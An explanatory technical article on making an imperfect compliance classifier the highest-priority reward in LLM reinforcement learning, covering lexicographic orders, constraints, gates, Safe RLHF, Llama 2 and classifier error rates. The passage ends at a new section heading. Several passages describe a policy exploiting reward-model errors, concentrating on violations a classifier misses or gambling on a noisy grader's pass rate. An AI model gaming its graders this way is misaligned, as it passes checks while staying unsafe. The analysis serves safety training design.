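# Imperfect Compliance Classifiers as the Highest-Priority Training Reward

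## What does it mean to put a compliance classifier first in the reward?

Developers build a large language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then learns from example answers, and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers, receives a score for each one, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. In this last stage, a developer may want to teach the model both to do what users ask and to follow a set of rules, with the rules taking priority whenever the two conflict.

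A *compliance classifier* is an automated check for whether a training output breaks a rule. Developers need one because nobody can read millions of outputs by hand. It may be a cost model, a network trained on human harm labels to give each response a harm score, as in Safe RLHF, an early method for language models. It can also be a rule-based grader, a program or prompted language model that checks written rules one by one, as in OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards. Both kinds make errors, and putting one first in the reward means its verdict overrides every other part.

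### Fine-tuning by reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model is a *policy* that gives a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible responses $y$ to each prompt $x$. A reward function $r(x,y)$ scores the response, as in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025). For a maths problem, a short program can compute the score by checking the answer. For most other requests, developers train a second network, the reward model, on human comparisons between pairs of answers, and use its score in place of human judgement.

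The stand-in is imperfect. A policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, so training usually subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The full objective is

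$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is a price: it settles how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the starting model, in the account of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). The best possible policy under this objective has a simple closed form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as

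$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_0(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the objective for any policy equals $\beta$ times ($\log Z(x)$ minus the KL divergence between that policy and $\pi^*$). The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

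The exponential grows quickly. Suppose the starting model gives some odd response once in a million samples, and the reward function scores it 1 and every other response 0. With $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the odd response rises to roughly 2 per cent of the output. With $\beta = 0.05$ the multiplier is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and the odd response makes up 99.8 per cent. These figures are the same whether or not the score of 1 was correct.

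*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a very large $\beta$ leaves the policy close to where it started, while a $\beta$ near zero concentrates it on the highest-scoring responses the starting model could already produce. Real training only approximates the formula, since the network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly and the optimiser takes finite steps. Not everyone keeps the penalty, and Dymetman cites recent work on long chains of reasoning that argues for dropping it as too conservative.

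### The case for ranking compliance first

The easiest way to teach two goals is to add their scores, but then enough task success makes up for some amount of rule-breaking. That trade-off is fine if the second goal is brevity, but not if it is a rule like "do not help anyone build a weapon" or "do not delete the customer's records", because such rules are meant to hold no matter how much breaking them would improve task success.

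Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *SPA*, make this argument for language models and call for a "trustworthy-before-helpful" order. They object to weighted sums because a fixed weight does not adapt to how risky a query is, and because even a marginal loss of harmlessness can be unacceptable in a high-stakes query, such as one from a user with thoughts of self-harm. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, add the more practical point that a designer may want a system to be as safe as possible without knowing in advance how safe it can be. Such a designer cannot set a sensible limit but can still specify that safety comes first.

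The argument does not apply to every rule. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) analyze strict priorities mathematically, with AI safety in mind. They concede that such priorities suit only goals that allow no trade-offs, and that these goals may be uncommon in practice. A typical content policy covers mild breaches as well as grave ones, and most people would accept a tiny chance of a mild breach in return for a useful answer. So the case is strongest for a short list of severe prohibitions.

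### Four forms of priority

"Compliance first" can mean several things in code. Here $r$ is the task reward and $c$ is the classifier's score, where higher is worse. If the classifier gives only a verdict, $c$ is 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. $R(\pi)$ and $C(\pi)$ are the averages of $r$ and $c$ over the responses of the policy $\pi$.

| Form | What training aims for |
|---|---|
| Strict priority order | Rank $\pi$ above $\pi'$ if $C(\pi) < C(\pi')$, or if $C(\pi) = C(\pi')$ and $R(\pi) > R(\pi')$ |
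| Constraint | Maximise $R(\pi)$ subject to $C(\pi) \le d$ |
| Gate | Maximise $\mathbb{E}[\,g \cdot r\,]$, where $g = 1$ if the classifier passes the output and $g = 0$ if it flags it |
| Large fixed penalty | Maximise $\mathbb{E}[\,r - \lambda c\,]$ for a large $\lambda$ that the designer picks |

A strict priority order, or lexicographic order, works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. It permits no trade whatever: the smallest improvement in compliance outranks any gain in task reward. Some scores from Huang and colleagues show the order at work. They compared three ways of training the same small Llama model and had GPT-4o rate the results out of 10. Their own method reached 9.90 on harmlessness and 7.14 on helpfulness. A rival called Self-Criticism reached 9.65 and 7.68, and a version of Reward Soups, which blends reward signals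 by weight, reached 9.90 and 6.17. A plain sum puts Self-Criticism on top, by 17.33 to 17.04. The strict order puts it last, because of a quarter of a point of harmlessness, and uses helpfulness only to separate the two methods at 9.90. (They tie at 9.90 because the table stops at two decimals, a detail that turns out to matter.)

Under a *constraint* the designer names a limit $d$ and training looks for the best task reward within it. The usual method attaches a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to the limit and solves

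$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \, \max_\pi \; R(\pi) - \lambda \,\big(C(\pi) - d\big).$$

In practice, $\lambda$ rises while the average cost exceeds the limit $d$ and falls once the cost is below it. This stops the policy from exceeding $d$ to gain more reward, but within the limit extra compliance brings no benefit. If $d$ allows flags on 1 per cent of responses, the best policy will tend to use that 1 per cent on the prompts where a violation increases reward most. A separate limit on each response would prevent this.

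Training with a large fixed penalty works much like training with a limit on the flag rate. For any given $\lambda$, the KL-regularised optimum of either objective is $\pi_0 \exp((r - \lambda c)/\beta)$, up to rescaling, so a flag multiplies a response's probability by an extra $\exp(-\lambda/\beta)$. The difference is that the designer fixes the penalty in one case and the limit in the other. Gains in average task reward can outweigh a fixed penalty, however large. With task reward between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 10$, no single flagged response can outscore an unflagged one. But the objective is an average, so a policy scores higher if it gains more than 0.1 in average task reward by raising its flag rate by one percentage point.

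A gate gives the task reward only if the output passes the classifier. OpenAI uses a softened version in production. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the scheme used to train GPT-5, which rewards responses to safety-related prompts by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. For borderline outputs, whose safety score falls between 0 and 1, greater helpfulness can make up for lower safety. For example, a perfectly helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 gets the same reward as a perfectly safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.5.

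Even with a hard gate, a model can trade some chance of passing for a higher score if the verdict is uncertain. Suppose a prompted grader sometimes gives different verdicts on the same text. A response worth 1 that passes 60 per cent of the time then scores 0.6 on average, more than a response worth 0.5 that always passes. A gate also gives zero to both a violation and a useless but harmless reply, so the reward doesn't favour the harmless one. Yuan and colleagues address this by counting "indirect" helpfulness, so that a refusal that explains itself and offers safe alternatives scores above zero.

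### Why one number cannot hold a strict order

No finite penalty for violations gives compliance strict priority. Suppose a good safe outcome is worth 1, a mediocre safe outcome is worth 0.5, and a violation is worth −1,000. A gamble that leads to a violation with probability $\varepsilon$ and to the good outcome otherwise is worth $1 - 1001\varepsilon$, which is better than a certain mediocre outcome whenever $\varepsilon$ is below about 1 in 2,000. Raising the penalty to a million lowers that threshold to about 1 in 2 million, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. Under a strict order, the gamble must lose for every $\varepsilon$ above zero.

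Classical expected utility theory rules out such preferences with the *continuity* axiom. Under this axiom, if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Shakerinava and colleagues drop the axiom for a single "infinitely bad" outcome and show that representing preferences then takes two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected utility given safety. Options are ranked by the probability of staying safe, and expected utility is used only to break ties.

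Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a broader result for reinforcement learning. If a single reward function reproduces some way of ranking policies on several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards reproduces it too. A strict priority order is not a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases such as two rewards that rank all policies identically, and neither is a constraint. The result concerns the whole ranking of policies. For any one fixed, non-random policy, a designer can always find a scalar reward that makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate set that weaker notion aside because training rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward also has to rank the flawed policies that training will produce.

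Huang and colleagues prove that the sum $\lambda G_a + G_b$ of a harmlessness score $G_a$ and a helpfulness score $G_b$ does reproduce the strict order once $\lambda$ is large enough. This is compatible with the earlier result because they rank single responses, not gambles, and because the required $\lambda$ depends on the smallest gap between two unequal harmlessness scores. It equals $2M$ divided by that gap, where $M$ is the largest absolute value of the helpfulness score. With whole-number scores from 1 to 10, the smallest gap is 1 and any $\lambda$ above 20 suffices. If the harmlessness score can take any value on a continuous scale, the smallest gap shrinks toward zero and the required $\lambda$ grows without bound.

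### Slack

Continuous scores cause a second problem, which is worse in practice. Under the strict order, task reward counts only between policies that tie on compliance. If the classifier returns a real number, two policies will almost never tie, so task reward will almost never count. A pass-or-fail verdict does not fix this, because policies are compared on their average pass rate, which is also continuous. A standard language model gives every possible text some probability, so its violation rate never reaches exactly zero, and another policy can always have a slightly lower one.

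The remedy is a tolerance, or *slack*. Skalse and colleagues build it into their algorithms. The learner finds the best available score on the first goal, keeps every action that comes within a tolerance $\tau$ of that best score, and picks among the survivors by the second goal. For policies that learn by gradient steps, as language models do, the same idea becomes a constrained problem with Lagrange multipliers:

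$$\text{maximise } K_2(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_1(\theta) \ge k_1 - \tau,$$

where $\theta$ are the policy's parameters, $K_1$ and $K_2$ are its scores on the two goals, and $k_1$ is the level that training has already reached on the first. So a strict order with slack turns into a constraint, with one difference: the limit comes from what training found achievable, and the designer chooses only the margin. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference with a journey. Slack is a demand to arrive at most 20 per cent later than the fastest possible time, and a threshold is a demand to arrive within 30 minutes.

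The size of the margin can change which action is chosen, as a three-way choice from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) shows. Action *a* has a compliance value of 0 and a task value of 10, action *b* has −1 and 20, and action *c* has −0.2 and 15. The strict order picks *a*. A margin of 0.5 also admits *c*, which is chosen for its higher task value. A margin of 1.5 admits all three, so *b* is chosen. The mathematics doesn't determine the right margin, so an expert has to set it. The margin also applies at every step of a longer task. Skalse and colleagues bound the total loss on the first goal at $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\tau$ is the margin at each step and $\gamma$ is the discount on later steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is a hundred times the margin for one step.

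Skalse and colleagues' experiments, on small simulated worlds rather than language models, show what can happen under strict priority when the first goal is hard. In one, an agent crosses a grid that contains unsafe squares, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of moving in a random direction. The safest algorithm was one of their own, but it never earned any task reward, probably because any route to the goal carries some risk, though they do not say so. Two of their other lexicographic algorithms were less safe and earned the most. In another world, a car had to get through an intersection in dense traffic, and every algorithm crashed about as often as a random driver. The lexicographic ones still improved at reaching the destination, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. One could judge this less charitably when the first goal is a safety rule, because training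 that cannot make progress on the rule goes on to optimise for the second goal anyway.

Self-Priority Alignment (SPA) is a worked example for language models. In theory, its first stage optimises harmlessness fully, and its second optimises helpfulness while keeping harmlessness at its best or at an acceptable level. Huang and colleagues regard the first stage as infeasible. The method is well defined under conditions like convexity, where repeated small improvements lead to the one best solution, but a deep network with billions of parameters does not meet those conditions. There is no reliable way to find the optimum for harmlessness, so there is no way to stay at it while improving helpfulness.

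SPA approximates the priority order with pairs of responses. For each prompt, the model writes several candidates, scores each from 1 to 10 on harmlessness and on helpfulness, and then writes an improved version. After filtering out unstable scores, SPA forms pairs in which the preferred response is either more harmless, or equally harmless and more helpful, and trains the model to favour the preferred one. Because the scores are whole numbers, small differences in harmlessness can count as ties, and helpfulness then determines which response is preferred. Skalse and colleagues suggest a similar method, rounding values to low precision so that the rounding error serves as the tolerance. The formal definition in *SPA* is also looser than the word "strict" in its abstract suggests, since it requires only that the first goal meet a preset threshold.

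On prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset, SPA raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmlessness score from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness score substantially, from 5.23 to 7.14. The harmlessness gain is small enough that the reliability of the judge, GPT-4o, matters. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on harmlessness 91 per cent of the time for this model and dataset, and 82 per cent of the time on a second dataset, WildGuard.

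### The verdict and the truth

Every formula so far uses the classifier's score rather than actual compliance. The classifier can miss a violation or flag a compliant response. The counts below are invented and assume a batch of 10,000 responses, 100 of which break a rule, and a classifier that misses 10 per cent of violations and flags 5 per cent of compliant responses.

| | Classifier passes it | Classifier flags it |
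|---|---|---|
| **Response complies** | Correct pass (9,405) | False positive (495) |
| **Response breaks a rule** | False negative (10) | Correct flag (90) |

At those error rates, 495 of the 585 flags, about 85 per cent, fall on harmless responses, because harmless responses are so much more common than violations. A strict order stops task success from making up for a violation by stopping it from making up for any flag, so each of those 495 mistaken flags counts as heavily as a real violation, however useful the response. With a weighted sum, a very good answer can still score well despite a mistaken flag.

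For a pass-or-fail reward with KL regularisation, Dymetman proves that as the KL coefficient $\beta$ shrinks, the optimal policy approaches the starting model restricted to outputs that pass, with their relative proportions intact. His toy example has five outputs with starting probabilities of 10, 22, 18, 25 and 25 per cent, of which the first three pass. In the limit, the probabilities of those three rise to 20, 44 and 36 per cent, and the other two fall to zero. Suppose the third output is a violation that the classifier missed, and the fourth is a good answer that it wrongly flagged. Training then doubles the probability of the violation and eliminates the good answer. It also changes the mix of outputs that the classifier receives, so error rates measured before training may not hold afterwards.

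## How does a learned cost model serve as the first priority, and how often is it wrong?

Training changes the outputs that a classifier has to judge, so a developer who gives a learned classifier first priority needs to keep retraining it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this for three rounds with a small language model, Alpaca-7B. They report the cost model's accuracy in each round and how the policy changed.

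### Building the cost model

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues asked labellers to judge helpfulness and harm separately. A labeller who has to say which of two answers is better overall must decide how much harm outweighs how much help, and people will decide this differently. In their example, a user wants help becoming a serial killer. One response refuses and the other gives advice, so labellers rank the advice as both more helpful and more harmful. Each response also gets its own safety label, which is "safe" only if the response poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Two responses to the same prompt can therefore both be safe or both be unsafe.

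Labellers agreed with one another somewhat more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety, compared with 61.65 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. The data used to train the cost model therefore still contains a lot of disagreement.

The cost model is a copy of LLaMA-7B with a new final layer that outputs one number, the cost $c(x,y)$. For each pair of responses, call the more harmful one $y_h$ and the less harmful one $y_l$, and let $s$ be $+1$ for an unsafe label and $-1$ for a safe one. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

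$$-\log \sigma\big(c(x,y_h) - c(x,y_l)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(s_h\, c(x,y_h)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(s_l\, c(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The ranking term, on the left, is small when the more harmful response has the higher cost. The two classification terms are small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs. A response with a cost of 2, for instance, adds about 0.13 to the loss if its label is "unsafe" and about 2.13 if its label is "safe".

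The classification terms make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Comparisons alone cannot set that boundary, because adding 5 to the cost of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged. In the conference version of the paper, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested a cost model without the classification terms on the data from round one. It matched 69.5 per cent of the human rankings but only 55.4 per cent of the safety labels, and no threshold separated safe responses from unsafe ones. With the terms, the figures were 74.47 and 95.62 per cent, so the safety labels apparently improved the ranking as well.

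### From a limit on each response to a multiplier

Dai and colleagues first state the goal as maximising average task reward while keeping the cost $c(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every response the policy might produce. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they limit the average cost instead, $C(\pi) \le d$. This weakens the priority, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero. They set $d$ to 0 in round one and −3 in the later rounds, which leaves less room for such offsets.

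Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, using the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k \big(\hat{C}_k - d\big).$$

Here $\hat{C}_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a step size. The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive. With $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and an average cost 2 above the limit, one update raises $\lambda$ by about 8 per cent. The policy trains on a combination of reward and cost proportional to $(r - \lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$, so the cost has half the total weight when $\lambda = 1$ and five-sixths when $\lambda = 5$. Compliance comes first only in the sense that $\lambda$ has no upper bound while the average cost stays above the limit.

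Errors in the cost model therefore do damage in two ways. If it ranks two responses in the wrong order, training pushes the policy towards the more harmful one. If its zero point is off, $\lambda$ ends up too high or too low, which changes how training treats every response, including those the cost model ranks correctly.

### Accuracy over three rounds

In each round, the latest policy wrote three to six responses to each prompt in a new set. People labelled the responses, and Dai and colleagues trained new reward and cost models before fine-tuning the policy again. The table gives the cost model's test accuracy. The last row, based on the pair counts in the conference version, shows how many of the responses in each round's labelled pairs were unsafe.

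| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the more harmful of two responses | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Classifies a response as safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
| Unsafe share of responses in the labelled pairs | 51% | 30% | 11% |

The cost model's task changed after round one, so the fall in its classification accuracy does not mean that it got worse. In round one, 3,491 of 5,318 prompts were safety-related ones that the policy did not yet handle well, and none came from red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. By round three, there were only 942 such safety-related prompts, and 636 prompts came from red-teaming against earlier versions of the policy. Most of the crude violations had gone, and the rest were probably harder to recognise.

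A single accuracy figure also becomes less informative as violations become rarer. If the test set for round three had the same mix of responses as that round's labelled pairs, a classifier that passed every response would have been right about 88.5 per cent of the time, more often than the cost model.

Accuracy also counts missed violations and false positives together. Human labellers judged 2.45 per cent of the final policy's responses harmful. If the cost model was still wrong about 14 per cent of responses at that point, missed violations could account for at most 2.45 percentage points of the errors. The rest, more than 11 per cent of all responses, would be compliant ones that it flagged. The true error rate may differ, since the test set did not consist of the final policy's outputs, but with violations this rare, any rate near 14 per cent must consist mostly of false positives.

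### What happened to the policy

Human evaluators judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the policy's responses after round three. They also preferred the final policy on helpfulness, by a wider margin than on harmlessness. These judgements are more convincing than scores from the cost model would have been, because training had optimised the policy for those scores. However, the evaluators were the project's own crowdworkers, so any harm that this group tended to overlook could have gone unnoticed in both training and evaluation.

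The cost model misclassified about one response in seven, but training with it still produced a large improvement. Two likely reasons are that much of Alpaca-7B's harmful output was blatant and that later rounds used new data. Before round two, red-teamers found that the model answered a question about the ideal murder weapon by refusing, suggesting weapons, and then refusing again. Dai and colleagues added prompts that exposed such weaknesses to the next round, and the final policy declined this question without suggesting any weapons. The experiment does not separate the benefit of the constraint from the benefit of three rounds of new labels.

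Dai and colleagues also compared their moving multiplier, $\lambda$, with seven fixed weights on the cost (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100). The highest three and lowest two improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is a little surprising, because a fixed weight equal to the final $\lambda$ has the same theoretical optimum. Perhaps the best fixed weight lay between the values they tried, or perhaps changing $\lambda$ during training helps a short run get closer to the optimum.

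Another test used the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, and harmlessness improved much less than with the full cost model. An ordinary classifier is trained only to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, not specifically to score a mildly harmful response much lower than a gravely harmful one. Early in training, when many responses are unsafe, that difference in scores is needed to steer the policy toward less harmful responses.

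### Llama 2's safety gate

A gate needs no multiplier. *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early example, which Meta used to train its Llama 2-Chat models. Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, with scores $R_s$ and $R_h$ between 0 and 1, where higher is better. It also tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. The reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15, \\ R_h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

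Helpfulness does not count on a tagged prompt. On any other prompt, the helpfulness score applies unless the safety score is below 0.15. Training then rescales the result and subtracts a KL penalty.

On Meta's safety test set, the threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, meaning that 89 per cent of the responses below it were unsafe, but 45 per cent of all unsafe responses scored above it. If one of these missed responses answers an untagged prompt, its reward is its helpfulness score. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the tags, because the reward for a tagged prompt is the safety score even when that score is above the threshold.

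The precision would be lower on everyday prompts. For illustration, if half of the test responses were unsafe, the published figures would imply that the threshold wrongly flags about 7 per cent of safe responses. With the same error rates, if only 1 in 100 responses were unsafe, as might be the case on everyday prompts, fewer than 1 in 10 flags would be correct.

The gate does not enforce a strict priority order either. A flagged response receives its safety score as its reward rather than zero, so a flagged response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a higher reward than an unflagged one with a helpfulness score of 0.05.

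The accuracy of Meta's safety reward model also depends heavily on the choice of test pairs. The model picked the response that annotators preferred in 94.3 per cent of pairs where they had rated it "significantly better", but in only 55.3 per cent where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Its average on the safety test set was 64.5 per cent, barely above the helpfulness reward model's 62.8 per cent. A strict order on these scores would give a nearly random judgement the same force as a clear violation, which is a practical reason for the slack described earlier.

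### Do comparisons spoil the cost model?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that training on comparisons is itself a mistake. When two responses are both harmless, labellers still have to rank one as more harmful, and the ranking term raises that response's cost, possibly above zero. Pandit and colleagues also argue that because a prompt with $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ safety labels, the comparisons should increasingly outweigh the labels as $K$ grows.

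They illustrate the point with two safe responses. One has a fixed cost of −0.9, and labellers always rank the other as more harmful. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, the best cost $c$ for this other response satisfies

$$\sigma(c) = \frac{N}{K}\,\big(1 - \sigma(c + 0.9)\big).$$

Five responses give $N/K = 2$, and the solution is then about 0.1, on the unsafe side of zero.

The calculation is correct, but it does not describe the loss that Dai and colleagues published. That loss includes a classification term for both responses in every pair, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of comparisons. Replacing $K$ with $N$ in the equation gives $\sigma(c) = 1 - \sigma(c + 0.9)$, and the solution is $c = -0.45$ however many comparisons there are. More generally, if the other safe responses have negative costs and the labels are consistent, the ranking term cannot pull a safe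 response above zero, because at zero the classification term pushes down harder than the ranking term pushes up. (A second worked example in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* treats the safer response as the one that should have the higher cost, which reverses Safe RLHF's convention. With the order corrected, the loss comes to about 0.4 rather than the reported 12.2.)

A real network can still misjudge safe responses because it has to fit many thousands of noisy examples with one set of parameters. The better evidence for the criticism is empirical. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model gave high costs to harmless text containing alarming words. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, the response said this was unrealistic without a lockpick and suggested a locksmith. Safe RLHF's model scored the response 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while their own model scored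 it 0.05. Safe RLHF's model also gave an unsafe score to a response that refused to help obtain sensitive government information and called social engineering dangerous and unethical.

They also tested both models on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, after training theirs on the matching training data.

| | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Unsafe responses missed | Overall accuracy |
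|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's cost model | 422 of 466 | 0 of 534 | 57.8% |
| Pandit and colleagues' model | 22 of 466 | 8 of 534 | 97.0% |

An accuracy of 57.8 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 84.54 to 95.62 per cent that Dai and colleagues reported. The two results could come from different versions of the cost model, test examples or input formats. The errors are also consistent with a threshold set far too low, which would catch every violation but flag nearly everything else as well. Testing other thresholds would show whether the model ranks responses badly or merely has its zero point in the wrong place. A misplaced zero point would be much easier to correct than a reliance on keywords.

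### A plain classifier and a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues replace the cost model with an ordinary classifier trained on safety labels rather than comparisons. They fine-tune the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat and add a layer that outputs a probability of harm. The training set has 2,500 prompt–response pairs, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and harmless text containing sensitive words. Any response that could assist malicious use counts as unsafe, whatever the user's apparent intent.

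They also replace the moving multiplier with a fixed $\lambda$ and maximise

$$R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(C(\pi) - d,\, 0\big).$$

Unlike the large fixed penalty discussed earlier, this one applies only to the excess over the limit.

They prove that if task rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by no more than $\varepsilon$ and earns at least as much task reward as the best policy that stays within the limit. This is because exceeding the limit by more than $\varepsilon$ brings a penalty larger than $R_{\max}$, which task reward cannot offset. The proof assumes that average reward is never negative. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the required $\lambda$ doubles. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerated excess of 0.01, $\lambda$ must be at least 100.

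The word "certifiable" in the title refers to this bound. The bound applies only to the exact optimum, which training may not reach, and only to the classifier's average score, which can be low while actual harm is high. Pandit and colleagues fault Safe RLHF for satisfying its limit only on average, but they acknowledge that their own objective also limits only the average. They also use a smaller $\lambda$ in practice than the theorem may require. When they raised it to 30, every response fell on the safe side of their classifier's boundary, but many became much less helpful.

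A related method does limit the cost of individual responses when the model answers. It samples $N$ candidates and returns the one with the highest value of $r - \lambda \max(c - d, 0)$, where $r$ is the reward score, $c$ the cost score and $d$ the cost limit. If at least one candidate is within the limit, a large enough $\lambda$ ensures that the chosen one exceeds it by at most $\varepsilon$. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 when the same selection used Safe RLHF's models. The bound again applies to the estimated cost, which can differ from the true cost, and Pandit and colleagues note that when the scores contain errors, drawing more candidates does not always improve the choice.

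### How strong are the new results?

The most useful experiment swaps the cost model and the training objective separately. Human evaluators then judged the responses of the four resulting policies.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
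| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new classifier alone raises the share of safe responses by 11.3 percentage points, and the fixed penalty alone raises it by 6.3. Together they raise it by 29.6 points, far more than the sum of the two. Helpfulness does not fall, so the gain does not come simply from refusing more often. A classifier with fewer false flags plausibly lets a firm penalty discourage unsafe responses without punishing good ones.

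This seems to conflict with Dai and colleagues' finding that an ordinary classifier made a poor cost signal. The classifiers differed in their training data and probably in their starting network, so the two results can't show whether comparisons help. Llama-2-7B-chat had already gone through Meta's safety training, while Safe RLHF's cost model started from plain LLaMA-7B. Some of the new classifier's advantage may come from that safety training rather than from dropping the comparisons.

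The new classifier also makes mistakes. On 1,000 prompts from Pandit and colleagues' test data, it passed 898 responses from their policy, which was trained to satisfy it. Human experts judged 56 of those unsafe, so the classifier missed a violation in about 1 in 18 of all the policy's responses. Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 230 of the same responses, of which 13 were unsafe. About 94 per cent of the responses each model passed were safe. The main difference was that the cost model flagged far more safe responses.

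XSTest, an outside benchmark, supports the same conclusion. It has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful ones, and Pandit and colleagues combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. On their own policy's responses, their classifier scored 0.96, Safe RLHF's scored 0.32 and human judges scored 0.92. Pandit and colleagues aim to be close to the human score, but scoring above it is not a good sign. On the harmless prompts, the classifier accepted 241 responses and the humans accepted 225, so it passed at least 16 responses that people rejected.

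Other comparisons deserve less weight. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, 106 of the new policy's responses were classified as safe, against 22 of Safe RLHF's, but the classifier was the same one used to train the new policy. In direct comparisons on 1,172 prompts, human judges gave the new policy a win rate over Safe RLHF's of 59 per cent on harmlessness and 54 per cent on helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. Its win rates on harmlessness were only 52 per cent against SACPO and 51 per cent against P-SACPO, two methods that align a model in separate steps.

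Most of these test prompts also come from the same collection as the classifier's training data. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that 2,500 examples cannot cover the range of unsafe requests a deployed model would receive, and that a yes-or-no label does not record how severe a violation is. A score of 97 per cent on familiar kinds of data is weak evidence of how well the classifier detects kinds of violation missing from the training examples.

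### Allowing for a wrong score

Recent work still builds on the constrained approach, but some of it no longer assumes that the score is right. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, start from the concern that the measure used in training may differ from the one that matters after deployment, because of human bias, modelling error or changes in the data. They train the policy against the worst case in a set of possible measures:

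$$\min_\theta \, \max_{\xi \in \Xi} \; f_\xi(\lambda_\theta).$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\lambda_\theta$ for how often the policy takes each action in each situation (not a multiplier), and $f_\xi$ for the overall cost under the measure $\xi$. If $\Xi$ contains only possible Lagrange multipliers, this is the usual constrained problem. If it contains several candidate reward functions, the policy has to do well under the least favourable one. A developer could in principle use several candidate cost functions in the same way. A response that one plausible cost model scores as safe and another scores as harmful would then no longer be an easy way to gain reward.

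Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge under certain conditions, and in an experiment on safety alignment for a language model, training converged as predicted. This does not show that the method catches more violations. They suggest that a natural choice of $\Xi$ is every measure within a fixed distance of the estimated one, where the developer chooses the distance. If the distance is too small, the set may leave out the true measure of harm, and if it is very large, almost any useful answer will look harmful under some measure in the set.

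## How does a rule-based grader do the job, and where does it err?

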